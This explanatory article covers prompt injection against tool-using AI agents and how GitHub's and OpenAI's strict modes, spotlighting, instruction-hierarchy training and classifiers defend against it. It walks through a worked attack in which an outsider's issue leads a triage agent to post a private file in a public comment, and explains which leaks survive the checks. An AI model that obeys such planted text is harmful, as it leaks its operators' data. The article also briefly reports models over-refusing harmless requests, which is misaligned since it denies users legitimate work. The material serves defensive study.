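# Strict-mode defences against prompt injection and why some injections survive them

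## Prompt injection in agents and the purpose of a strict mode

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model acts on them as if the software's owner or user had written them. In a plain chatbot, the result may only be a silly answer. An agent is a language model that calls tools (search, email, code, payments) in a loop to finish a task, so planted instructions can make it delete a file or leak a document. Several agent products now have a strict mode, a setting that gives the agent less freedom in order to limit that harm.

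### The agent loop

An agent begins by assembling a prompt, the text that it will send to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt is a list of items, each with a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The model receives the list as one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments that software cuts text into. It then either writes a final reply or outputs a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program around the model runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final reply, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

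To open a file or send a message, the model writes a request, which ordinary code then carries out or refuses. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so a web page that the agent read at its third step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth, unless the program has replaced the history with a shorter version to save space.

Ordinary programs receive different kinds of input through separate channels. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, points out that an agent instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls in a single context, with separators between them. The separators are only more text, and models do not reliably keep the inputs separate.

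In a simple example, a small company keeps its product's code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature. Each new issue starts an agent that reads it, sorts it and posts a comment suggesting a next step. Some answers depend on internal documents, so the company also lets the agent read its private files. GitHub's *IssueOps* documentation describes a similar workflow, in which a triage assistant examines the title and description of each new issue and may reply with at most two comments. The access to private files was added for this example.

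### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a passage, would instead obey instructions inside it. A day later the programmer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), though the phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May. He modelled the term on SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the input contains a command of its own. Developers building products on GPT-3 were making the same mistake by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string.

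These early cases are direct injections, in which the hostile text arrives in the user's turn and the user is usually the attacker. An indirect injection arrives in content that the agent reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or an issue. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built for the purpose. The attacker needs no direct access to the victim's system. They may plant the text on a page that a search later retrieves, or email it to an assistant that reads the inbox. A user may also copy the text from a website and paste it into the chat. This last case does not fit neatly into either category, because the text is in the user's turn but the user means no harm.

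The use of the term "prompt injection" has changed since then. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for instructions from a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which leaves out hostile users. Willison has complained about the opposite change, in which many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. He thinks the confusion does practical damage because developers who mistake prompt injection for a way to embarrass the model's vendor conclude that it is not their problem.

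Indirect prompt injection is the most important form for agents. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 studied it, including most of the papers on agents. They found that the attacks in 30 of the 37 papers aimed to hijack what the model or agent does, while those in only four aimed at confidential data. The two goals overlap more than these counts show, since an attacker who wants data from an agent will usually have to hijack its actions first.

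### Four stages of an attack

An attack on the issue-sorting agent passes through four stages, and a defender can try to stop it at any of them.

1. Arrival: an outsider opens an issue that contains instructions meant for the agent, and the text enters the prompt.
2. Compliance: the model treats those instructions as part of its task and asks for a tool call that serves them.
3. Action: the program around the model carries out the call, in this case by reading a private file.
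4. Exit: data or damage leaves the system, in this case when the file's contents appear in a public comment.

Nothing has gone wrong when the injected text arrives, because reading strangers' issues is the agent's job. Whether the model obeys the text is a matter of chance. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests. Posting a comment is itself a tool call, so the theft takes at least two passes through the agent loop, one to read the private file and one to post the comment. The company running the agent permits both calls. They become a theft because text from the private file ends up in the comment at an outsider's request, and a check that considers each call in isolation can easily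 miss that.

The exit stage also covers harm that involves no leak. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, the company's product for running agents on repositories. It notes that an agent that holds no secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues. The harm can also be a wrong answer in the reply to the user, if the planted text persuades the model to misreport what a document contains. This attack needs no further tool call.

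Other authors divide the sequence differently. OpenAI distinguishes a source, which is a way to influence the system, from a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The source corresponds roughly to arrival, and the sink to action and exit. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) counts seven steps, including persistence in the agent's memory and spread to other systems and users. Its steps cover a whole campaign, whereas the four stages cover a single run of one agent, which makes it easier to say where a particular defence acts. *The Promptware Kill Chain* presents its steps as an aid to thinking, with blurred boundaries between them, and the same applies to the four stages.

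The example is realistic. Levi reports in *GitLost* that the security company Noma found a flaw in GitHub Agentic Workflows that let an outsider use an issue in an organisation's public repository to extract data from its private ones. Noma disclosed the flaw in July 2026, and Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed case of attackers exploiting it.

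### What the attacker controls and knows

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) says that disagreements about how well a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. In the version the paper describes as standard, the defence must protect the integrity of consequential actions (writes, messages, payments) and the confidentiality of whatever the agent can reach. The developer's system prompt and the user's direct input are trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including retrieved documents, tool results, the output of other agents and the agent's own stored memory. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel and knows how the system works,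 including the defence, but cannot alter the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules.

"Untrusted" here means that a text has no authority to give the agent orders, whether or not it is confidential. The company's private files are confidential but still untrusted, because someone may have pasted a stranger's text into one of them.

Deciding what to trust is partly a matter of judgement. *Trident* (2026), a design that divides an agent among three language models, trusts the user fully and so does not address direct injection. Narisetty and colleagues also trust the user, but warn that this assumption fails when someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text. *Trident* also lets an administrator declare a whole source trusted, such as the user's own calendar, provided that no attacker can write to it. The design assumes that these declarations are correct, but an administrator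 could easily overlook that a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers does not qualify. *Trident* trusts none of its three models. GitHub's design likewise assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it should not and will abuse its legitimate channels.

It is not always clear what counts as an attack. A user who tells an agent to complete the items on a shared to-do list has given control to anyone who can edit the list, so an editor can direct the agent by adding an item, without any injection. *AttriGuard* (2026) distinguishes this case from one in which outside text may supply facts for the task but the user has not authorised it to determine which action the agent takes. Many real requests fall between the two. The issue-sorting agent, for example, would be useless if the issue could not influence its comment.

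Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary most. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design, so its attacker knows the prompt templates and the format of every tool. The study distinguishes an attacker who also knows the exact task and file names from one who must write a text that works whatever the user asks. *AttriGuard* considers both a "realistic" attacker, who knows nothing of the defence and cannot see the session, and an adaptive one, who knows the defence and the user's task and can watch the agent's inputs and outputs as it runs. The attacker in *Trident* falls between these two, knowing the design but seeing only effects that reach the outside world, such as an email that arrives.

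The outsider in the running example resembles *Trident*'s attacker, because the outsider can read the agent's public comments but not its prompt. How much an attacker can learn matters a good deal when interpreting test results. A static attack, whose text the testers fixed before anyone built the defence, represents an attacker who learns nothing. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defended agent's behaviour, is a harder and more informative test.

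### The lethal trifecta

Whether an injection can steal data depends on what the agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send that data out. The issue-sorting agent has all three because it can read private files, reads public issues and can post comments. Willison gives a similar example. GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, was a single tool that could read public issues, access private repositories and publish proposed code changes.

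By June 2025 Willison could list more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors had fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Such fixes help less when users combine tools from different makers, because no single vendor controls the combination. These routes are also easy to overlook, since data can leave through a request to a web address, an image that loads or a link the user is shown and clicks.

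Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft, but each removal limits the agent in a different way. Without the private files, the issue-sorting agent gives poorer answers. Without access to strangers' issues, it cannot do its job. If it drafts comments for an employee to approve, it keeps most of its use but no longer works unattended. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, passes on the rule that an agent processing a party's information should have no more privileges than that party. This rule would bar the agent from private files whenever it handles a stranger's issue.

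The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An agent that could only read and close public issues would pass it, but an outsider might still get the agent to close every open bug report.

### Text-level and action-level defences

Defences can be text-level or action-level. A text-level defence marks, cleans or classifies the text that reaches the model, or trains the model to ignore planted instructions. For the issue-sorting agent, this might be a filter that scans each new issue for suspicious passages. An action-level defence is ordinary code outside the model that decides which tool calls and data transfers to allow, for example a rule that no run started by an outsider's issue may open a private file. Narisetty and colleagues call the two types in-band and out-of-band. Wang and colleagues divide defences into text, model and execution groups, the first two of which are text-level here.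 Text-level defences act at arrival and compliance, and make the model less likely to obey planted instructions. Action-level defences mostly act at action and exit, though code that passes on only issues written by the company's own staff would act at arrival. Their decisions don't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, but are only as good as the rules behind them. A rule that permits comments, for example, also permits misleading ones. David C advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards like these than on keeping hostile text away from the model.

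### What a strict mode is for

A strict mode packages such safeguards as a setting, on by default or chosen by the user, that places fixed restrictions on an agent. Makers also call it hardened or lockdown mode. They expect some injections to get past the model, so the mode limits what those injections can achieve. Because the restrictions also make the product less useful, OpenAI first offered its version to a small group of users at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026), and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because its limits do not depend on the judgement of another AI system that an attacker could also fool. He also inferred that ChatGPT in its default settings must lack robust protection against a determined data thief.

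Vendors use the name for quite different sets of rules, so a buyer cannot tell from it alone which of the four stages a product defends. ChatGPT's version concentrates on the exit stage by limiting outgoing network requests, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page states that the mode does not stop injections from appearing in what the model reads. The strict mode in GitHub's *Security Best Practices* blocks write permissions and restricts network access. GitHub also has a separate "lockdown mode" for its Model Context Protocol server.

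## What published strict modes enforce

GitHub and OpenAI have documented their strict modes in enough detail for an outsider to examine each rule. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, strict mode checks the file in which a developer configures an agent. A separate system of containers, a firewall and delayed writes restrains the agent once it runs. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode instead turns off or limits the ChatGPT features through which a conversation could send data out.

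### GitHub's checks at compile time

GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June 2026. A developer writes a file that describes the agent's task in plain English, with settings above it in a block called the frontmatter. The settings determine what starts the agent, what it may read and which web domains it may contact. A compiler converts the file into a locked version, which GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, runs. Strict mode adds tests to this conversion. If the settings fail a test, the compiler reports an error and the developer has to change them.

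Strict mode does not allow the agent to have write access to the repository. According to GitHub's *Error Reference*, the compiler rejects settings such as `contents: write`, which would let the agent change the repository's files, and the suggested fix is to use safe outputs instead. Two permissions with "write" in their names remain available, according to GitHub's guide to read permissions. One lets the workflow charge Copilot model calls to the organisation's plan. The other, `id-token: write`, lets it request a short-lived token for logging in to a cloud provider. That token cannot change anything in the repository, but its access at the cloud provider depends on settings the compiler cannot check, so the compiler prints a reminder to check them.

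Strict mode also checks the network settings. The compiler rejects a bare `*` in the list of permitted domains, since that would permit the whole internet. It requires a domain list for any custom tool server that runs in its own container, and it requires the model engine to work with GitHub's firewall.

GitHub's documentation is inconsistent on other network rules. The *Error Reference* treats missing network settings as an error, but according to an early 2026 version of *Security Best Practices*, strict mode applies secure defaults automatically. The documents also conflict on custom domains, which matters more. According to the *Network Configuration Guide*, strict mode accepts only named bundles of domains, such as `python` for the sites that distribute Python packages, and an author who needs any other domain must turn strict mode off. According to *Network Permissions*, strict mode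 accepts custom domains and only gives a warning when an author lists a package site individually instead of using its bundle.

GitHub most likely relaxed the rule during 2026 and did not update every page. The *Error Reference* fits the looser version, since it advises authors who used a bare wildcard to list specific domains. If the looser version is current, strict mode limits the agent to listed domains but does not ensure that those domains are safe.

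Several smaller rules close off particular mistakes:

- GitHub's *Frontmatter* lists two settings that strict mode refuses. One would let software packages run their own scripts during installation, and the other would switch off the check for blocked or outdated compiler versions.
- GitHub's *Glossary* describes a dangerous combination in which a stranger's proposed code change starts a workflow that has the repository's full permissions, and the workflow then downloads and runs the stranger's code. Without strict mode the compiler warns about a configuration that risks this. With strict mode it stops.
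- A guard restricts the flow of data from private repositories to public places. Strict mode rejects the settings that would switch it off, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026).

The compiler also pins actions, the reusable steps that workflows use from other projects. It replaces each reference with the fingerprint of an exact version, so the action's owner cannot later substitute different code. The diagram in GitHub's *Security Architecture* places pinning before the strict-mode tests, which suggests that pinning applies to every workflow.

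Strict mode is on by default, and a workflow compiled without it fails if it runs on a public repository. But all these rules apply to the developer, and compilation finishes before any attacker opens an issue. GitHub acknowledges that this layer controls which components may load and how they connect, but not what happens at run time. None of the checks tests for the lethal trifecta as a whole, so a developer could pass them all with an agent that reads private files, reads strangers' issues and posts public comments.

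### The container, the firewall and the missing secrets

At run time the agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and network. GitHub's design assumes an attacker may take over everything in that container. Three other containers, which the agent cannot alter, control its contact with the outside: a firewall, a proxy for model calls, and a gateway to the tool servers.

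The firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a program that blocks any destination not on the allowlist. Its setup process drops its permission to change the routing rules before it launches the agent. The default list covers basic infrastructure such as certificate services, Ubuntu and common package mirrors. An entry for a domain includes all its subdomains, so `github.com` also permits `api.github.com`. The firewall normally filters by domain alone, so an author who wants to permit one address on a site and block another must let it decrypt the traffic, which GitHub recommends only where necessary.

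In ordinary GitHub Actions, passwords and access tokens sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read, so a hijacked agent that can run shell commands could collect them. GitHub therefore moved the model key into the proxy that carries the agent's model calls. The gateway holds the tool servers' credentials and starts each server in a separate container.

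The proxy does not distinguish between callers inside the agent's container, so hostile code running there could still use the model, though it could not steal the key. GitHub's later specification also allows the agent a read-only GitHub token, although GitHub had written of giving agents "zero access to secrets". The firm guarantee is therefore that the agent holds no credential that can write to GitHub.

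Isolation complicates coding work, because an agent needs compilers, interpreters and scripts to test what it writes. Copying these into the container would duplicate existing setup work and lengthen the list of permitted domains. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the host machine's files and hides selected folders behind empty ones. The firewall, the proxy and the gateway each keep a log that lets the owner reconstruct what a misbehaving agent did, though logging doesn't prevent the misbehaviour.

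### Safe outputs and the threat-detection job

An agent needs to do more than read to be of much use for sorting issues, so safe outputs let it propose changes without making them. When the agent calls the tool for adding a comment, the tool only writes the request to a file. After the agent finishes, GitHub Actions passes the file to a separate job with write permission. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the workflow's author chooses which types of change the agent may request, and that most types have a default limit. For example, the default limits per run are one comment, one new issue and ten review comments on lines of code.

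The specification requires the checks to run in this order:

1. Does the request have the right form for its type?
2. Is the number of requests within the limit? If not, the job rejects the whole batch.
3. Clean the text, removing items such as malicious links and strings that look like credentials.
4. Remove links to domains that are not on the list, where the author has set one.
5. Is the target repository on the allowlist? Without a list, the agent may write only to its own repository.
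6. Replace temporary labels for items that do not exist yet with their real numbers.
7. Carry out the change.

If any of the first six steps fails for a request, the seventh does not run. All seven are ordinary code that checks the form, quantity, links and destination of a request. They cannot determine whether a comment makes sense or contains something that should have stayed private.

GitHub gives that judgement to the threat-detection job, which runs after the agent exits and before anything is written. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the job as a second use of a language model, by default the same engine as the agent's, prompted to look for threats. The model receives the proposed changes and the workflow's original instructions, and reports whether it detects a prompt injection, a leaked secret or malicious code. If it detects any of these, or if the detection process breaks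 down, the workflow fails and the write jobs do not run.

The job can also return a warning, which lets the change proceed. For a proposed code change, the job adds a review asking for corrections, so a person has to approve the change before it is merged. A comment goes through no such approval, so anyone can read it as soon as the job posts it.

The detector has no write permission and no access to the original agent's running state, so an attacker cannot use it to make changes directly. But it reads text that the attacker may have influenced, and could be misled in the same way as the agent. It is effectively a text-level defence applied near the point of output. Workflow authors may add conventional security scanners or replace the model with them. GitHub gives no measured detection rate for the job.

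Code changes also face a fixed rule about protected files, which include the lists of outside software a project installs, its automation settings, and the files that give coding agents standing instructions. A planted change to one of these could affect later runs. GitHub's *Glossary* says the default response is to refuse the change, while the options in *Threat Detection* make the default a request for human review. Either way, the change cannot enter the project without a person's approval.

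The specification has a similar rule for stored memory. Each run has one of four trust levels, and a run cannot write to memory that higher-level runs read. An agent that handled a stranger's issue therefore could not leave false data for an agent that trusts only approved content.

### One issue, from arrival to comment

Suppose an outsider opens an issue containing planted instructions, and the company's issue-sorting agent runs under all of these rules. Before the agent starts, the system checks the role of whoever triggered the run, but the company has to let everyone through because many bug reporters are outsiders.

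Filtering content by author could stop this attack. On public repositories, GitHub by default hides content from the agent unless it comes from an owner, member or collaborator. But an issue-sorting agent with this filter would miss most of the issues it is meant to sort, and GitHub gives triage bots as an example of a workflow that should allow all content. The company could instead let the agent read only issues that a maintainer has labelled as approved, but then a person would have to look at every issue first.

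The company chooses to accept all input. Ordinary code cleans the issue's text, for example by stripping control characters, but it doesn't remove a plainly worded instruction. The agent reads that instruction, and the model follows it.

The attacker cannot make the agent edit code or close issues, because the agent has no write permission and the company has enabled only comments. The agent also cannot send anything to the attacker's own server unless the server's domain is on the allowlist. It can read a private file, however, because the company wanted it to. A workflow's default token cannot read private repositories, so the company must have supplied a credential that can, and no strict-mode rule described above forbids supplying one.

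The agent then asks to post a comment that contains a passage from the file. The request has the right form, stays within the limit of one comment and is addressed to the issue that started the run. If the passage is ordinary prose from an internal design document, it contains no suspicious links and nothing that resembles a password, so the fixed content checks would not block it.

The threat-detection model may still detect that the comment has little to do with the issue or seems to quote an internal document. But GitHub defines secret leaks as exposed keys, tokens, passwords and credentials, which doesn't cover a design document, so the model would have to identify the injection from its effects.

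The other defence is the guard on private data, which checks where data came from and where it is going, so it could block the comment whatever the comment said. It is less certain that the guard applies here, because the specification describes the default for "private workflows", while the issue-sorting agent runs in a public repository and reads from private ones. If the guard covers this case, fixed code prevents the theft; otherwise, the outcome depends on a language model's assessment of the comment. The GitLost flaw exposed private data by a similar route.

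If the comment passes, the job posts it with a footer linking to the run that produced it. The company can then trace the leak, but the attacker may already have read the comment. Even so, GitHub's rules limit the attacker to one comment in one place, instead of anything a process on the machine could do.

### What Lockdown Mode disables

OpenAI lists these changes to ChatGPT under Lockdown Mode:

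- **Web browsing:** ChatGPT reads only cached pages, which are copies stored earlier.
- **Images:** It may not display images in ordinary responses or fetch them from the web. Users can still upload images and generate new ones.
- **Deep research and agent mode:** Both are off. In deep research, ChatGPT compiles a report from many sources, and in agent mode it carries out tasks on websites.
- **Canvas:** Users cannot approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.
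- **Files:** ChatGPT cannot download files for data analysis, but can still work on those that the user uploads.
- **Apps:** On personal and small-business accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes made through them, where these conflict with its protections.

The mode limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages. Opening a live page sends a request to the server that hosts it, and the server's owner can record that request, including any text in the web address. An agent can therefore give data to an attacker just by opening a page. When ChatGPT reads a cached copy, no live request leaves the network that OpenAI controls, so the attacker's server has nothing to record, even if the model follows the planted instructions. The limits on images, Canvas and downloads close other routes by which a request could leave.

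This means that results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI says it disabled features entirely where it could not provide strong safety guarantees. The mode does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing.

Lockdown Mode's restrictions are least uniform for apps. In a managed workspace, such as a large company's, an administrator decides which apps and actions remain available to users, guided by OpenAI's risk ranking. OpenAI ranks reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing through one, because reading has no visible effect for an attacker to observe, though it can supply the data to be stolen. Writing through a trusted app is acceptable only if the administrator is confident that nobody untrusted can see the result. OpenAI advises against any write action whose visibility is broad or uncertain.

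A comment on a public issue falls in that last group. GitHub's safe outputs allow such comments after checking them, but OpenAI advises its most cautious customers not to permit them. OpenAI can be stricter because Lockdown Mode serves people who are talking to an assistant and get most of what they want from it in the conversation, whereas the issue-sorting agent can deliver its work only by posting comments.

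### Network controls in two coding agents

Two coding agents have narrower controls that cover only network access. In one of them, OpenAI's Codex, a developer who turns on internet access can set a domain allowlist and choose which HTTP methods the agent may use. The method indicates the type of web request, such as fetching a page or submitting a form. Permitting only fetching removes the usual means of uploading data, although the address of a fetched page can still carry some. OpenAI labels the internet access setting "Elevated Risk". Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex.

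GitHub's Copilot coding agent also has a firewall, and its default allowlist includes common operating-system package sites, container registries, the package registries of popular programming languages, certificate authorities and the hosts that a testing tool downloads web browsers from. Organisation owners can set the firewall's rules for all their projects.

This firewall covers less than the one in Agentic Workflows. It applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not to tool servers or the steps that prepare the machine. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. In Agentic Workflows, all traffic from the agent's container goes through the firewall, and the agent reaches its tool servers only through the gateway. Both products have a firewall and an allowlist, so a customer comparing feature lists could easily miss the difference.

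### The rules by stage

The table groups the main rules under the four stages of an attack. It lists each compile-time rule under the stage at which the resulting restriction takes effect.

| Rule | Product | Stage | Fixed code or model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write permissions for the agent | GitHub strict mode | Action | Fixed code |
| No bare wildcard in the domain list | GitHub strict mode | Exit | Fixed code |
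| No opt-out from the private-to-public guard | GitHub strict mode | Exit | Fixed code |
| Pinned actions | GitHub compiler | Outside the four stages; guards against altered third-party code | Fixed code |
| Filter on authors | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Arrival | Fixed code, using people's roles and labels |
| Cleaning of incoming text | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Arrival | Fixed code |
| Isolated container without write credentials | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Action | Fixed code |
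| Firewall with an allowlist | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Exit | Fixed code |
| Safe outputs: type, number and target of changes | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Action | Fixed code |
| Safe outputs: cleaning of text and links | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Exit | Fixed code |
| Threat-detection job | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Action and exit | Model's judgement |
| Protected files | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Action | Fixed code, with human review in some settings |
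| Cached browsing, limits on images and downloads | Lockdown Mode | Exit | Fixed code |
| No network access for Canvas code | Lockdown Mode | Exit | Fixed code |
| No deep research or agent mode | Lockdown Mode | Action and exit | Fixed code |
| Limits on apps | Lockdown Mode | Action and exit | Fixed code, with an administrator's choices in managed workspaces |
| Domain allowlist and HTTP methods | Codex | Exit | Fixed code, with the developer's choices |
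| Firewall on command-line processes | Copilot coding agent | Exit | Fixed code |

No rule in the table acts at the compliance stage, when the model either follows or ignores the planted text. The modes mostly limit what the model can do afterwards.

### What the makers exclude

GitHub puts side channels and covert channels outside its threat model. A side channel leaks information through behaviour, such as how long a task takes or which error it produces. In a covert channel, a hijacked component deliberately signals through something not meant to carry messages. The design also depends on the hardware, the operating system's core and the software that runs the containers being secure. A flaw in any of these may cause the layers above it to fail.

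The specification lists a remaining risk for each threat it discusses. For prompt injection, the agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within its limits, which is a fair description of the leaked design document. Pattern matching for credentials is only moderately effective, because new formats get past it. A misconfigured allowlist may permit the wrong repository. To address these risks, GitHub proposes monitoring, periodic review and narrow permissions, all of which depend on the customer. In the project's public description, GitHub tells users that even with careful supervision "things can still go wrong".

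OpenAI warns that in Lockdown Mode, an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still influence the model and make its answer wrong. For example, a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to summarise a contract could receive a summary distorted by hidden text in the contract. The mode's rules would not apply because no data would leave. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the mode prevents all data theft. It lists apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as possible routes.

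These statements are specific enough to be useful to a buyer, but they only describe how the defences are designed. Neither the Lockdown Mode help page nor GitHub's security architecture gives attack success rates with and without the restrictions.

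## How rules that separate content from instructions work

The strict modes of GitHub and OpenAI mostly limit the damage after a model has followed planted instructions. Developers also use content boundary rules, which are meant to keep the model from treating untrusted text as instructions. Marking untrusted text and training the model leave the words in place but change how the model interprets them. Classifiers and cleaning steps remove or alter some of the words, and author filters withhold whole items based on who wrote them.

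### Delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest technique is to leave the untrusted text unchanged, put a symbol before and after it, and tell the model in the system prompt not to obey anything between the symbols. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft call this delimiting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They use "spotlighting" to cover delimiting and two stronger versions of the same idea.

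In datamarking, the program replaces every space in the untrusted text with a special character. "The export button does nothing" becomes `The^export^button^does^nothing`, and the system prompt explains that marked text is only material to work on. Datamarking puts a sign of the text's origin next to every word, including those of an instruction planted in the middle of a long document, where the nearest delimiter may be thousands of words away.

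In encoding, the program converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which looks like a string of random letters and digits. The model decodes it while doing the task. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 did most tasks almost as well with encoded documents, but GPT-3.5 made decoding mistakes and did noticeably worse.

An attacker who learns the delimiting symbols can write them into the text, so Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting. For datamarking, they suggested using a new random mark for each request. If the mark has k characters and the program draws each from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing it. With only five characters from a set of 20, the chance is one in 3.2 million. They also suggested placing the marks at random points between tokens, since not all text contains spaces.

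Datamarking reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from about 50% to about 3% in a summarising task. This result is now mainly of historical interest. The attacks were static, and each was designed only to make the model reply with a single keyword.

Hines and colleagues said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helped. Their intuition was that the marks make the boundary between trusted and untrusted text more obvious to the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a different explanation for Google's version. Google's program inserts a special token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, and a warning in the system instruction explains the token. The researchers found that this works mainly by changing how the software splits the text into tokens. Phrases that would otherwise trigger the model no longer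 look like instructions to it, but it can still summarise the email.

If Google's explanation is right, spotlighting works partly by making instructions harder to recognise, and the model may not have learned much about whose instructions to follow. The protection would then depend on details of the text and the tokens, and the researchers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. Whichever explanation is right, spotlighting assumes that the injected text cannot imitate the marks and that the model will follow the warning about them.

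### Training a model to rank instructions

A developer can add spotlighting to any model by editing the prompt, but the instruction hierarchy requires training the model. The OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method and tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The hierarchy ranks system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's earlier outputs and tool results.

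Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the goals set at higher levels, and misaligned if it opposes them or has nothing to do with them. If the system prompt sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request that it speak Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. A request that it become a gardening helper is misaligned, so the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

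To create training examples for aligned instructions, a language model writes a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" and splits it into parts. The researchers put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and train the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they train the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text.

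To cover indirect injection, the researchers trained an attacking model to insert instructions into search results, and rewarded it whenever this confused the target model. They then trained the target to give the answer it would have given without the inserted text. At run time, nothing removes or marks the injected text, and only the model's response to the prompt changes.

In this first version, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. This is cruder than the ideal they describe, in which a web page's invitation to click for a basketball score counts as aligned if the user asked about the game. The difference matters for the issue-sorting agent because bug reports often contain instructions, such as the steps to reproduce the fault, and an agent that disregarded them all would sort issues badly. The trained model sometimes refused harmless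 requests that resembled attacks, though mostly on tests designed to provoke this.

Later work has concentrated on producing better training examples. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, lists several reasons why the hierarchy is difficult to train. A model may fail a test because it could not carry out the higher-ranking instruction, rather than because it ranked the instructions wrongly. Conflicts between instructions can be subtle, and a model can score well by learning to refuse too much. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning with new attacks generated during training. On GPT-5-Mini, average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

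*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates training examples without anyone having to judge the answers. It pairs two conflicting instructions for processing a piece of text, each of which a short Python program can carry out. Running both programs gives one response that obeys the higher-ranking instruction and one that obeys the lower, and the model learns to prefer the first. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels. Its training also accounts for the severity of a violation, penalising the model more for overriding a platform's safety rules than for a conflict lower down.

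All of these methods depend on correct labels. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models learn to give some roles more weight than others even from ordinary training data, because in most recorded conversations the model follows the system prompt. Text wrongly given a privileged label therefore gains influence over the model.

Developers can cause this mistake themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that developers usually build summarising tools by pasting the document into the same message as the request to summarise it. They recommend putting the task in the system message and the document in a separate message. GitHub's *Templating* explains how a workflow's author can insert the text of an issue into the agent's task prompt. If the issue and the prompt reach the model as a single message, its role label cannot show which words a stranger wrote. The hierarchy depends on injected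 text arriving with a low rank and on the model recognising when that text conflicts with what the developer or user wants.

### Classifiers and removal

A classifier reads a piece of text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. One widely used example is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the model that runs an agent. *RAISED* (2026) describes a typical way to use it. The classifier gives each new tool response a safety score. If the score is below 0.5, the program replaces the entire response with a short notice that it omitted the data because of a detected injection. Otherwise the agent receives the response unchanged.

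In this arrangement, a false alarm about a single sentence would make the issue-sorting agent lose the whole issue. The classifier also scores each response independently and without information about the user's task, so its score cannot reflect whether an instruction in the text fits what the user asked for.

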